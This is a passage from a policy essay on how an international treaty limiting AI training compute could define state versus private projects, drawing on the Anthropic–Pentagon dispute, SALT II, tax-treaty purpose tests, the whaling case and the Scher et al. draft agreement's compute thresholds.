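- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

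Hegseth also appeared to threaten to bar Pentagon suppliers from having "any commercial relations" with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls this a potential death sentence for a company that relies on Amazon for cloud services and Nvidia for chips. The government had previously reserved such designations for Chinese and Russian companies like Huawei and Kaspersky.

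OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps full control of the safety software around them, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Days later, OpenAI added language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

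These terms look much like the ones Anthropic had wanted. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asks why the Pentagon accepted from one company the restrictions it had just rejected from another. Part of his answer is that the wording may restrict less than it seems to. The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but the government usually describes its bulk collection of Americans' data as incidental. It has also kept some of its legal reasoning about what it may do with such data secret. OpenAI replies that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to them as they stood when it signed. This reply does not address secret interpretations of the laws already in force.

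A company that wanted an exemption would have to make concessions, the first of which would be accepting terms of use. It could negotiate those terms, but the sponsor would largely decide how to interpret them.

The published terms would also give OpenAI only a weak claim to be a state project. They govern how the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models and do not require OpenAI to train anything. OpenAI still employs the engineers, and nothing in the terms lets the Pentagon choose what they train. An exemption limited to contracted work would therefore not cover OpenAI's training runs, though an exemption for any model supplied to a government would.

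A firm that relies on state sponsorship or contracts also risks the government withdrawing them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a 2018 law about security in federal purchasing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed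 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's phrase was written to argue its case, and the California ruling shows that courts impose some limits. But Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum and then waited about six months for its first final ruling, while the training run in the earlier example takes 87 days. If a sponsor threatened to withdraw halfway through, and withdrawal could make the rest of the run unlawful, the developer would have to accept new terms or stop long before a court decided who was right.

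The sponsor's position is weaker after the training run. If the treaty limits only training, a company that has finished its model under a valid exemption can keep the weights even if it loses its sponsor. Companies would therefore want sponsorship to last only until training ends, while governments would want conditions that continue afterwards. A treaty could resolve this conflict by ending the right to sell or run the model when the sponsorship ends.

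A company that seeks state sponsorship could also lose control of its model. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this view, a company's control over its model is a risk to the government that depends on it. A sponsor that shared this fear would ask for its own copy of the weights, the right to approve changes to the model and perhaps a role in training. A company that agreed would gradually become a real state project, even if it had not intended to when it signed the first contract.

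These demands would raise the cost of switching in the model set out earlier, and for some companies they could outweigh the benefit of the exemption. They would deter a company less if it had no objection to the sponsor's terms, or if it found a government that asked for little. Anthropic's experience was with a powerful sponsor that had several other suppliers to choose from, and a small state with one sponsored company might have much less leverage over it.

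### Whether any laboratory has sought a contract to escape a rule

There appears to be no public evidence that an AI laboratory has sought a government contract to escape a rule. The Pentagon made its awards before SB 53 became law, so the law's clause on federal contracts can't have given the companies much reason to sign. OpenAI said it made its later agreement because the US military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the government and the laboratories. Companies choose such explanations with the public in mind, but a contract worth up to $200 million is reason enough to sign, even without an exemption from a law that caps fines at $1 million per violation.

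Anthropic's conduct even suggests the opposite. It gave up a large contract to keep its restrictions on use, while a company that valued government status mainly for legal protection would probably have accepted the new wording. But in February 2026 that status gave Anthropic very little protection, and refusing would have been harder if it had also meant giving up its next training run.

We can therefore learn little about a strict treaty from the lack of cases. Companies that want relief from existing law can also ask for it directly. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to give AI companies a narrow exemption from competition law through the annual defence bill. A statutory exemption is public and open to debate, but a contract may be secret, and its effect on a treaty's coverage could go unnoticed until another Party asked why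 a private company was training a model above the limit.

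## Stricter tests of ownership and clauses against circumvention

Whether a project counts as a state project depends on how the treaty defines one. If title to the weights or a contract of any size is enough, a company can arrange to get the classification it wants. Negotiators could respond by writing a stricter definition while keeping the distinction between states and companies.

The distinction between a government and a company can matter for safety. A defence ministry can keep a model's weights on a closed network and doesn't need to win customers, whereas a company has to sell access and satisfy its investors. Negotiators might reasonably think the same training run is less dangerous if a ministry conducts it, or more dangerous if their greatest fear is an arms race. Independent judges can also distinguish a government from a company that invokes its name, as they did in the NSO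 and GEO cases.

Besides the rules on state responsibility described earlier, drafters could borrow a test from trade disputes over subsidies, in which World Trade Organization judges have asked whether a "public body" exercises governmental authority. Drafters would also have to decide how large a government shareholding should count. The United States, for example, bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without taking a seat on its board.

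### Five tests and how to game them

Suppose again that a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP. A ministry would game the tests below to make its project look private, and a company would game them to make its project look state-owned.

**Share of equity.** This test is the easiest to apply, because inspectors can start with the share register. But a ministry could reduce its stake to 49% and keep a "golden share", which carries a veto over important decisions. A company could sell the ministry 51% with an option to buy the shares back after the training run. Chains of ownership also make the state's share ambiguous. If a state owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of the developer, the state can win ordinary votes at both levels, but its economic interest is only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. A ministry that wanted the developer to count as private would cite the 26%, while a company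 that wanted it to count as state-owned would cite the state's voting control.

**Power of direction.** The test of who decides what to train comes closest to what matters, because the real change in the five-step takeover described earlier came when officials began to make that choice. The evidence is harder to collect. A ministry could direct a company without written orders by letting a trusted manager know what it would buy. A company could also give a ministry the right to approve every training run, on the understanding that the ministry would approve them all. Inspectors could ask for an example of a run that the ministry had stopped, but the company could propose a run just so that the ministry could reject it.

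A test based on share of funding can draw on payment records, but the parties can choose the form of payment. A ministry could replace a grant with an advance order, cheap electricity or a loan guarantee. A company could accept a large grant and return most of it as a discount on the ministry's later use of the model. Inspectors would have to work out who bore the cost after all these transactions.

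The **public function** test is whether the project does the state's work, such as defence or border control. It works better for a system built for one task than for a general-purpose model, which can do some public work whoever trains it. A ministry could describe its training run as commercial research with possible military uses. A company could add translation for border guards to its project plan and call the whole run a public service.

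**Who receives the output.** A ministry's share of a model's output depends on how it is measured. For example, a ministry might hold one of the two copies of a model (50%) and provide 5% of the model's revenue, but generate 60% of its text because it sorts intelligence reports day and night. The share can also be manipulated, since a ministry that wanted a private label could find a few token customers, and a company that wanted a state label could give the ministry a huge free allowance. When training begins, inspectors have only a forecast because nobody has received any output yet.

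Some tricks that defeat one test produce evidence for another. A ministry with a golden share can keep its equity below 50%, but the veto that comes with the share is evidence that the ministry directs the developer. This makes it harder for a developer to game several tests at once, especially if different inspectors collect the evidence for each.

### One firm with 40% and then 60% state money

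Even with better tests, drafters still have to decide how widely to define the state. Suppose a treaty counts a developer as part of the state if public money pays for more than half of a training run. The company's run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP costs $84 million, of which the state pays $33.6 million, or 40%. If the state raises its share to $50.4 million, or 60%, and private investors pay $16.8 million less, the company counts as part of the state. The table also shows what happens if the drafters move the threshold.

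| Developer counts as the state above | State-only rule, 40% state money | State-only rule, 60% | Private-only rule, 40% | Private-only rule, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (wide definition) | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| 50% | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| 70% (narrow definition) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |

The wide definition stops a ministry from using private investors to avoid a state-only rule, but it also exempts a firm that gets most of its money from private investors from a private-only rule. Under the narrow definition, the ministry could avoid the first rule and the firm would be bound by the second.

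With a 50% threshold, the firm with 40% state money would change its status if the state took over just over $8.4 million more of the cost. That is very little compared with the $2 billion the exemption is worth in the earlier model. The treaty must also specify what the percentage refers to. If the company spends $1 billion a year, the state's $50.4 million is 60% of the cost of the run but about 5% of the company's spending.

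If a treaty contains only one of these rules, drafters can choose the definition of "state" that suits it. This is harder when the same definition governs two rules. A treaty might require state laboratories to admit inspectors but limit the size of training runs only for private developers. With a threshold of 30%, the firm with 40% state money would have to admit inspectors but could train a model of any size. Raising the threshold to 70% would let the firm with 60% state money keep inspectors out, though it would have to obey the size limit.

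### A wide definition for duties and a narrow one for exemptions

The best reply is to define a state project in two ways. A project would have to admit inspectors if it met any one of the five tests at a low threshold, such as 30% of the funding. To be exempt from the size limit, it would have to meet all five at a high threshold, such as 70%. Both versions of the firm would then have to admit inspectors and obey the limit. Under a state-only rule, where private developers have the exemption, the drafters would define "private" narrowly instead.

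The treaty would also presume that every large training run was covered, and whoever claimed an exemption would have to prove that it applied. The burden of proof decides cases in which the evidence is mixed, and re-labelling tends to produce such cases because the daily work suggests a different developer from the one named in the contract.

One drawback of this approach is that a university consortium that gets half its money from the state would bear both sets of duties, although it had no intention of avoiding either. Another is that there is still a threshold, so a firm with 69% state funding has a strong incentive to look for another 2%. But the state would now have to pay $58.8 million of the $84 million, direct the work and receive most of the output, which would make the project close to a real state project.

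Arms control has used a similar presumption. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Under its text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, if one side had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, all launchers of that type counted as intercontinental missile launchers. A plane of a heavy bomber type also counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev planes as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The side that wanted the exemption had to alter its planes, and the other side could check them with its own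 satellites.

An AI treaty could copy the presumption more easily than the method of checking. The differences in SALT II concerned what a plane could do, but a rack of chips doesn't show who owns the project. The evidence would be in contracts, accounts and interviews, which a rival state can't collect by satellite.

SALT II also limited how far one exemption could grow. Article VII excluded launchers used only for testing and training, but the two sides agreed not to increase their number significantly or convert them into ordinary launchers. A similar cap might protect an AI treaty better than any definition. In the earlier example, re-labelling cut a private-only rule's coverage from 90% to 20% of the world's computing power for frontier training. If the treaty had capped exempt projects at 15% of that power, coverage could not have fallen below 85%, even if every firm claiming state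 status had deceived the inspectors. The Parties would have to agree on how to divide the 15%, and each would want a large share.

### A general promise not to circumvent

Drafters can't foresee every arrangement, so they may add an anti-circumvention clause. In Article XII of SALT II, each side agreed not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The final phrase is broad enough to cover circumvention through a private company or a change of legal form.

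The breadth came partly from a disagreement. The joint draft of November 1975 (*SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library) listed "Non-circumvention" and "Non-transfer" as separate articles. The Soviet Union wanted an explicit ban on passing strategic weapons technology to other countries because it feared that the United States would supply cruise missiles to its European allies. In 1978 it tentatively offered to drop that demand in return for a general clause. But according to *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, the Soviet Union reportedly thought the clause would prohibit any transfer of cruise missiles or their technology. The United States insisted that it would not.

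Under Article XVII, the two sides would "consider" questions about compliance, such as this one, in a joint commission that could not impose an answer on either of them. The treaty never entered into force, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, so the clause has almost no record as a binding rule.

An AI treaty with a state-only rule could bar each Party from using a company, another state or a change of ownership to obtain a training run that it could not lawfully conduct itself. This wording would not help with a private-only rule, because the state may lawfully conduct any run. A treaty with a private-only rule should instead forbid Parties to grant state status to a project that private people still direct, pay for and use. Under either rule, the drafters should list the arrangements they already know about, such as sale and licence-back or engineers on loan.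 In 1978, cruise missile transfers were the obvious arrangement to list, and the general wording used instead only postponed the argument about them.

### Testing the purpose of a deal

A general clause doesn't define how circumvention differs from ordinary business. A ministry that buys a model from a company may want the model, the exemption or both. Tax treaties have a well-developed way to deal with mixed motives. They often reduce the tax on interest or dividends that cross a border, and some investors route payments through a company in a country the treaty covers only to get the reduction.

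The principal purpose test denies the benefit in such cases. Article 7 of the multilateral tax convention developed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reproduced in Garant's *Article 7*, sets out the steps:

1. The tax authority looks at "all relevant facts and circumstances".
2. It asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement.
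3. If so, it refuses the benefit, unless someone establishes that granting it would accord with the object and purpose of the relevant treaty provisions.

The benefit need not be the only or main purpose, and the authority does not have to prove what anyone was thinking. Once the authority has a reasonable case, the taxpayer has to justify the benefit. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law*, an article on the test, describes it as the minimum multilateral standard against treaty abuse. Most countries that signed the convention initially chose the test without adding more mechanical limits on who could claim benefits, according to International Tax Review's *MLI*.

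In an AI treaty, the test would work well against the $1 million contract used to exempt an $84 million training run. If the company first approached the ministry a week after the treaty took effect, and the ministry had no staff ready to use the model, it would be reasonable to conclude that gaining the exemption was a principal purpose of the contract. The company would then have to show that the Parties meant to exempt runs like this one.

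The test's early record in court is less encouraging for treaty drafters. Bennett Jones' *Jared Mackey and Wade Ritchie Analyze the SC Lowy Case* describes what is believed to be the first decision on the test anywhere, in which a Delhi tax tribunal ruled for the investor. Bloomberg Law's *India Ruling Reinforces Limits on Tax Agency's Treaty Actions* (2025) reports that in August 2025 an Indian court rejected another attempt to deny treaty benefits because the tax agency had not notified the public that it would apply the test. That omission is easy to avoid, but a British case raises a more basic problem.

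Burlington, an Irish investment company, bought a right to interest owed by the collapsed bank Lehman Brothers. Unlike the seller, it could reclaim British tax on the interest under the UK-Ireland treaty, and the price reflected this, as KPMG's *Treaty relief and purpose tests* explains. The interest was £90.7 million and the refund £18.1 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Appeal Court Upholds Irish Company's Tax Treaty Refund Claims* (2026). A purpose clause in the treaty denied relief if a main purpose of the deal was to "take advantage" of the article on interest. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled for Burlington. Simmons & Simmons' *Treaty WHT exemption not main purpose of loan acquisition* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that intending to obtain the benefit is not enough for the clause to apply, and that the buyer must also seek it in a way contrary to the treaty's object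 and purpose.

A company could make a similar sale to a ministry. The training run is worth more to the ministry because the ministry is exempt, and the price could reflect that. Under the reasoning in *Burlington*, this alone would not be abuse, since the ministry really is a state body, just as Burlington really was resident in Ireland. The outcome would depend on what the exemption was for, so negotiators should write its purpose into the treaty, for instance "to let a Party train models for its own defence, and not for sale". A purpose test can't easily supply a missing purpose later. *The PPT in Post-BEPS Tax Treaty Law* argues that such a test may not add requirements that the treaty's makers never intended.

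The same article ends with the question of whether a comparable test should govern how states perform their own treaty obligations. An AI treaty would need such a test, because under a private-only rule the government may itself have arranged the claim about who developed the model.

### Comparing a project's design with its stated aim

A government's intent is hard to prove, especially when its officials disagreed among themselves. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia's case against Japan described earlier, the International Court of Justice avoided the question of intent. The whaling convention lets a government issue permits "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", but the Court applied its own test. It asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research, and then whether the programme's design and implementation, including the number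 of whales killed, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

It declined to define science or to rule on the motives of individual officials. It compared Japan's plan with what the whalers did.

| Species | Yearly target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whales | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones and 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whales | 50 | 18 in total over seven seasons |
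| Humpback whales | 50 | None |

Japan kept the same targets and objectives despite these gaps, and also said it could get useful results from far smaller catches. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the permits.

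Japan had issued the permits to a foundation, the Institute of Cetacean Research, rather than a ministry. The Court did not need to decide whether the foundation was really part of the state, because its test concerned the hunt rather than the permit holder.

Suppose a ministry claims that it needs a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP to sort intelligence reports. Reviewers could ask whether it tried smaller models first and how it chose the size of the run. If the ministry planned for 5,000 analysts to use the model but only 200 did, they could ask why it then ordered a larger one. Under the judgment, selling whale meat to fund research did not by itself disqualify Japan's programme, but Japan could not kill more whales than the research needed in order to raise money. This suggests that a ministry could sell spare access to its model but could not train a larger model just because the public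 would pay for it.

The method is weaker when applied to AI because the Court could study seven seasons of catches, whereas a training run happens once and much of the evidence appears only after it ends. Reviewers would learn more from a ministry's second exempt run than from its first.

One of the four dissenting judges objected in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* that the phrase "for purposes of" necessarily requires a court to examine a state's aims. He also thought the majority had started from a presumption against Japan. That complaint has some force where a treaty does not specify who bears the burden of proof, but a treaty that explicitly placed the burden on the state would remove the objection.

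### Conditions that a state must meet in advance

The purpose test and the whaling judgment both apply after someone has claimed an exemption. Naval law took a different approach to private ships that became warships. In 1856 the Declaration of Paris abolished privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack an enemy. During the war of 1870, the King of Prussia invited private owners to put their ships into a volunteer navy, and critics asked whether this was privateering under another name. lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* gives this history and the text that eventually resulted.

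The convention gives a converted ship the rights of a warship only if it is under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flies. It also sets other conditions, most of which an AI treaty could adapt to companies that claim to be state projects.

| Condition for a converted ship | Possible condition for an exempt AI project |
|---|---|
| The state has direct authority and immediate control, and takes responsibility | The ministry decides what to train, and its government answers to other Parties for any harm |
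| The ship bears the external marks of a warship | The data centre and the model's records identify the project as the state's |
| A commissioned officer from the navy's list commands it | A named official approves each run |
| The crew is under military discipline | The engineers work under the ministry's rules on secrecy and conduct |
| The state announces the conversion as soon as possible in its list of warships | The state enters the project in a register before training starts |

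These conditions could deter re-labelling, because a government that only wanted to do a company a favour might hesitate to accept responsibility for its accidents, and the company might hesitate to put its engineers under a ministry's discipline. They also replace a general inquiry into ownership with facts that an inspector can check one at a time. However, "immediate control" is still a matter of judgment, and a ministry could appoint an official who signed whatever the company sent.

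The negotiators of 1907 left two questions open, and an AI treaty would have to answer both. They could not agree whether a state might convert a merchant ship into a warship on the high seas or only in its own harbours. A ship that converted at sea could leave a neutral port as a merchant and attack another ship a few days later. Similarly, an AI company could start training as a private developer and obtain state status as it nears the limit. Requiring registration before training begins would prevent this.

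They also could not agree whether a state might turn a converted ship back into a merchant ship before the war ended. A similar reconversion would suit an AI company that wanted state sponsorship only until training ended. The treaty could provide that a model trained under the exemption remains a state model permanently, so that no private firm may sell or run it. This rule would need to cover copies and later models trained from the same weights, or the company could modify the model slightly and call it new.

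### Who would judge the claim

All these tools need someone to apply them. The Hague Convention relied on each state to announce the ships it converted. SALT II relied on discussion between two rivals. The whaling case had an independent court, but the court's authority depended on states' consent. ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015) reports that on 6 October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about "living resources of the sea" from the Court's jurisdiction. The Conversation's *Japan’s whaling gambit shows it’s time to strengthen the rule of science* points out that international law allowed this, and that Australia had made a similar exclusion in 2002 to block a possible case about oil and gas in the Timor Sea.

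A Party that lost a case about an AI project could do the same if the treaty relied on such general declarations. The treaty should instead contain its own dispute clause and allow no reservations to it. A Party could then avoid adjudication only by leaving the treaty. Other states would notice the withdrawal and could respond by leaving too.

Courts are also slow. Australia filed its case on 31 May 2010 and won on 31 March 2014, 1,400 days later. In that time a developer could have completed sixteen consecutive 87-day training runs like the one in the example. A presumption of coverage would help only if the developer had to wait for a decision. The treaty could therefore require approval from a panel before training began, and the government making the claim would have no vote.

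In the earlier model, re-labelling is profitable while the chance of failure is below 0.6. Under prior approval, a refused developer would lose only the $0.2 billion it spent on switching, so applying would be profitable while the chance of refusal is below 1 − 0.2 / 2 = 0.9. The panel should therefore expect more doubtful claims. Prior approval would still be safer, because a refused developer would not yet have trained anything. A penalty for false documents would deter some of the worst claims, and a deadline for decisions would keep rival states from using the panel to delay a genuine project.

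The panel would also need to see contracts, budgets and internal messages, some of them classified. Its members could read them on the ministry's premises and publish only their conclusion. A government that refused even this would not meet the burden of proof, and its project would remain under the limit.

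## The argument for covering a training run whoever owns it

The approval panel would spend most of its time on contracts, budgets and internal messages, because the treaty would require it to decide who the developer really is. It could skip that work if the same limit applied to every developer. The argument for such a rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger of a model comes from what the model can do.
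2. Changing who owns a project is cheap compared with changing its training run.
3. Inspectors can measure a training run without knowing who owns it.
4. A treaty's coverage should therefore not depend on the owner.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs. In the article, reproduced online as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote, "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries." Part of his reasoning was that if the United States started the policy, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. An exemption for the American military would undermine that message.

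Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV applies the same limits on training runs to ministries and companies, because each Party agrees not to exceed them itself and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

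Yudkowsky and the researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone, but the argument doesn't require a belief that strong. Negotiators could accept all three premises because they feared a lesser harm, such as a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon.

### Whether the danger depends on the owner

The first premise is most convincing for accidents. If a training run produces a model that its developers can't control, it matters little whether they work for a ministry or a company. But the premise is only partly true, because the danger of misuse can depend on who owns the model. Scher and colleagues also list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the risks, and a government has more opportunity for these than most companies do. A company, on the other hand, may sell access to millions of strangers,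 some of them criminals.

A treaty could demand good security from anyone who trains a large model, which would answer the argument that states should be exempt because they guard their models better. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe what very good security might involve: computers cut off from the internet, strict background checks, biometric locks, and scientists who each know only part of the work. They propose these measures for an international laboratory, but none of them requires public ownership. Under such a treaty, ministries and companies would pass or fail on their security. Ownership is only a rough guide to security, and a developer can change its owner without improving its security.

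Re-labelling also makes ownership a worse guide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large training run carries a 1% risk of disaster if a ministry conducts it and 2% if a company does, and that the Parties would accept an average of 1.5% for exempt runs. If a share r of the exempt runs are really company projects with a new label, the average risk is

1% + r × 1%

and it exceeds 1.5% once more than half of the exempt runs are re-labelled. In the earlier example of lost coverage, states held 10% of the world's computing power for frontier training, and firms with another 70% obtained state status. Seven eighths of the exempt computing power would then belong to re-labelled firms. If runs were spread evenly across that computing power, the average risk would be almost 1.9%.

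Some negotiators will think states are more dangerous owners than companies, because states might use a model in war. That is a reason to limit ministries more tightly, but companies should still be limited, since a ministry could buy a company's model. Differences between owners can justify extra duties on top of a common limit. However, the common limit would forbid even a genuine state project that was safer than a company's, and negotiators who value such projects would be right to count this as a loss.

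### What it costs to change a training run

The company in the earlier examples could transfer title to its model for little more than lawyers' fees. But to obey the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to shrink its 6 × 10^25 FLOP run sixtyfold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a sixtyfold cut is equivalent to losing about 3.7 years of algorithmic progress (log 60 / log 3), which a contract can't make up for.

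But real nationalisation is expensive. A company that gives up its shares, managers and customers loses its business, and a government would need many billions of dollars to pay a fair price for a leading developer. If a treaty exempted only complete takeovers, few companies would seek one. This is a good objection to the second premise, and it supports a strict definition if negotiators insist on an exemption.

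The price of taking over a developer may deter some governments, but one that expected a model to decide a war might pay it willingly. It could then use the same engineers and chips for a training run of any size. A takeover can cost far more than a smaller run without reducing what the model can do.

A developer can misreport the size of a training run as easily as it can transfer title, so the premise that the run is hard to change holds only if someone checks it.

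### Measuring a run without knowing its owner

An inspector can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they were in use. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the 20,000 chips in the example reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, no matter who rents them.

Inspectors must first find the chips, and most of the methods that Scher and colleagues describe work regardless of who owns them. One H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, draws 700 watts, so 20,000 need 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can usually spot a site with more than 10,000 chips by its size, electrical substations and waste heat. For smaller sites, inspectors would rely more on sales records and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think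 anything below 100 may be quite difficult.

Inspectors must then distinguish training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. With 2025 algorithms, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. A company whose chips were connected by slow cables could serve its customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check whether it gave the same results.

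Ownership does affect how easily a project can hide. A company has to hide a forbidden run from its own government as well as foreign ones, whereas a government can tell its police and regulators not to look. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects as one of the main threats to their agreement. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill the example's data centre five times, and the official sales records would not show where the chips went.

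The third premise is therefore sound for a run that inspectors can reach but weaker for one they must first discover. An exemption for states would make the hidden project lawful without helping inspectors discover it.

### The limits in the Scher draft

The draft sets three limits, which apply to every developer.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
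| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The Party reports the code, data and expected size in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Forbidden |

Post-training means further training of a model after its pretraining, and the draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

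The definitions are meant to prevent several ways of evading the limits. A "training run" includes any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer can't leave reinforcement learning out of the count. Some developers train with less precise numbers, which lets a chip perform more operations per second. The draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a developer can't excuse a run by claiming a different purpose.

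Companies can still own chips. Under Article V, each Party must place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a facility it has declared to the coalition's technical body. A large data centre can stay where it is, under private ownership, if it accepts monitoring. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a shared site but could still use it remotely.

These rules would stop the example's training run under every ownership arrangement described so far, and nobody would have to read the contract to apply them. They would also stop the company from training the ministry's copy with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP under the $1 million contract, because that is six times the post-training limit.

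### Why the draft leaves sixteen chips unmonitored

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format. At full speed, 16 of them perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the time the run would take. The last column uses the earlier example's more ordinary rate of 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

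| Size of the run | 16 chips at full speed | 16 chips at 400 trillion operations a second each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 181 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 120 years | 297 years |

Developers rarely keep chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and an 8-bit format, in which the chips are about twice as fast, so they get the same times as in the middle column. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

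A group with sixteen undeclared chips could reach the reporting threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the limit on new models. By then, its model would probably be far behind models other developers trained before the agreement. The chips would cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would own enough to break the rule by accident.

The post-training limit is less secure. The same group could download an existing model and pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition might have to lower the monitoring threshold to eight chips, but that would only double the time to about 21 weeks.

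### What developers could still game

A developer could split a training run across sites. One hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, if they could train a single model efficiently over long distances. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. It also forbids owners to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and restricts research on training outside monitored facilities. These rules make the arrangement illegal, but clusters of this size are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

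Splitting a run over time may be easier. Article IV limits each run, but the draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. A developer could stop just below 10^23 FLOP, declare the post-training finished and start again. Inspectors could refuse to approve an obvious series of such runs, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and the example's 20,000 chips could complete one in about 21 minutes. The treaty should therefore count all the computation that has gone into a set of weights, including earlier versions. Splitting matters less for a small hidden cluster, because sixteen chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations however their owner divides the work.

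A company could also move its run to a country outside the agreement. The draft would make this difficult by restricting sales of AI chips to such countries. Companies in those countries could still rent chips inside the coalition, where inspectors would monitor them.

Better algorithms weaken the limits even if every developer obeys them. If the computation required continues to fall by a factor of three each year, then in about 4.2 years a run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. A group with sixteen chips could complete such a run in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2.

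Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold over time. Scher and colleagues object that monitors would eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient. The ban would apply to both government and company researchers. They admit the ban is controversial, and it would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips because a few people with common hardware could do some of the research.

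A treaty could instead use a measurement of the model itself, such as perplexity, which, unlike a FLOP count, reflects better algorithms. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's measurements as a first step.

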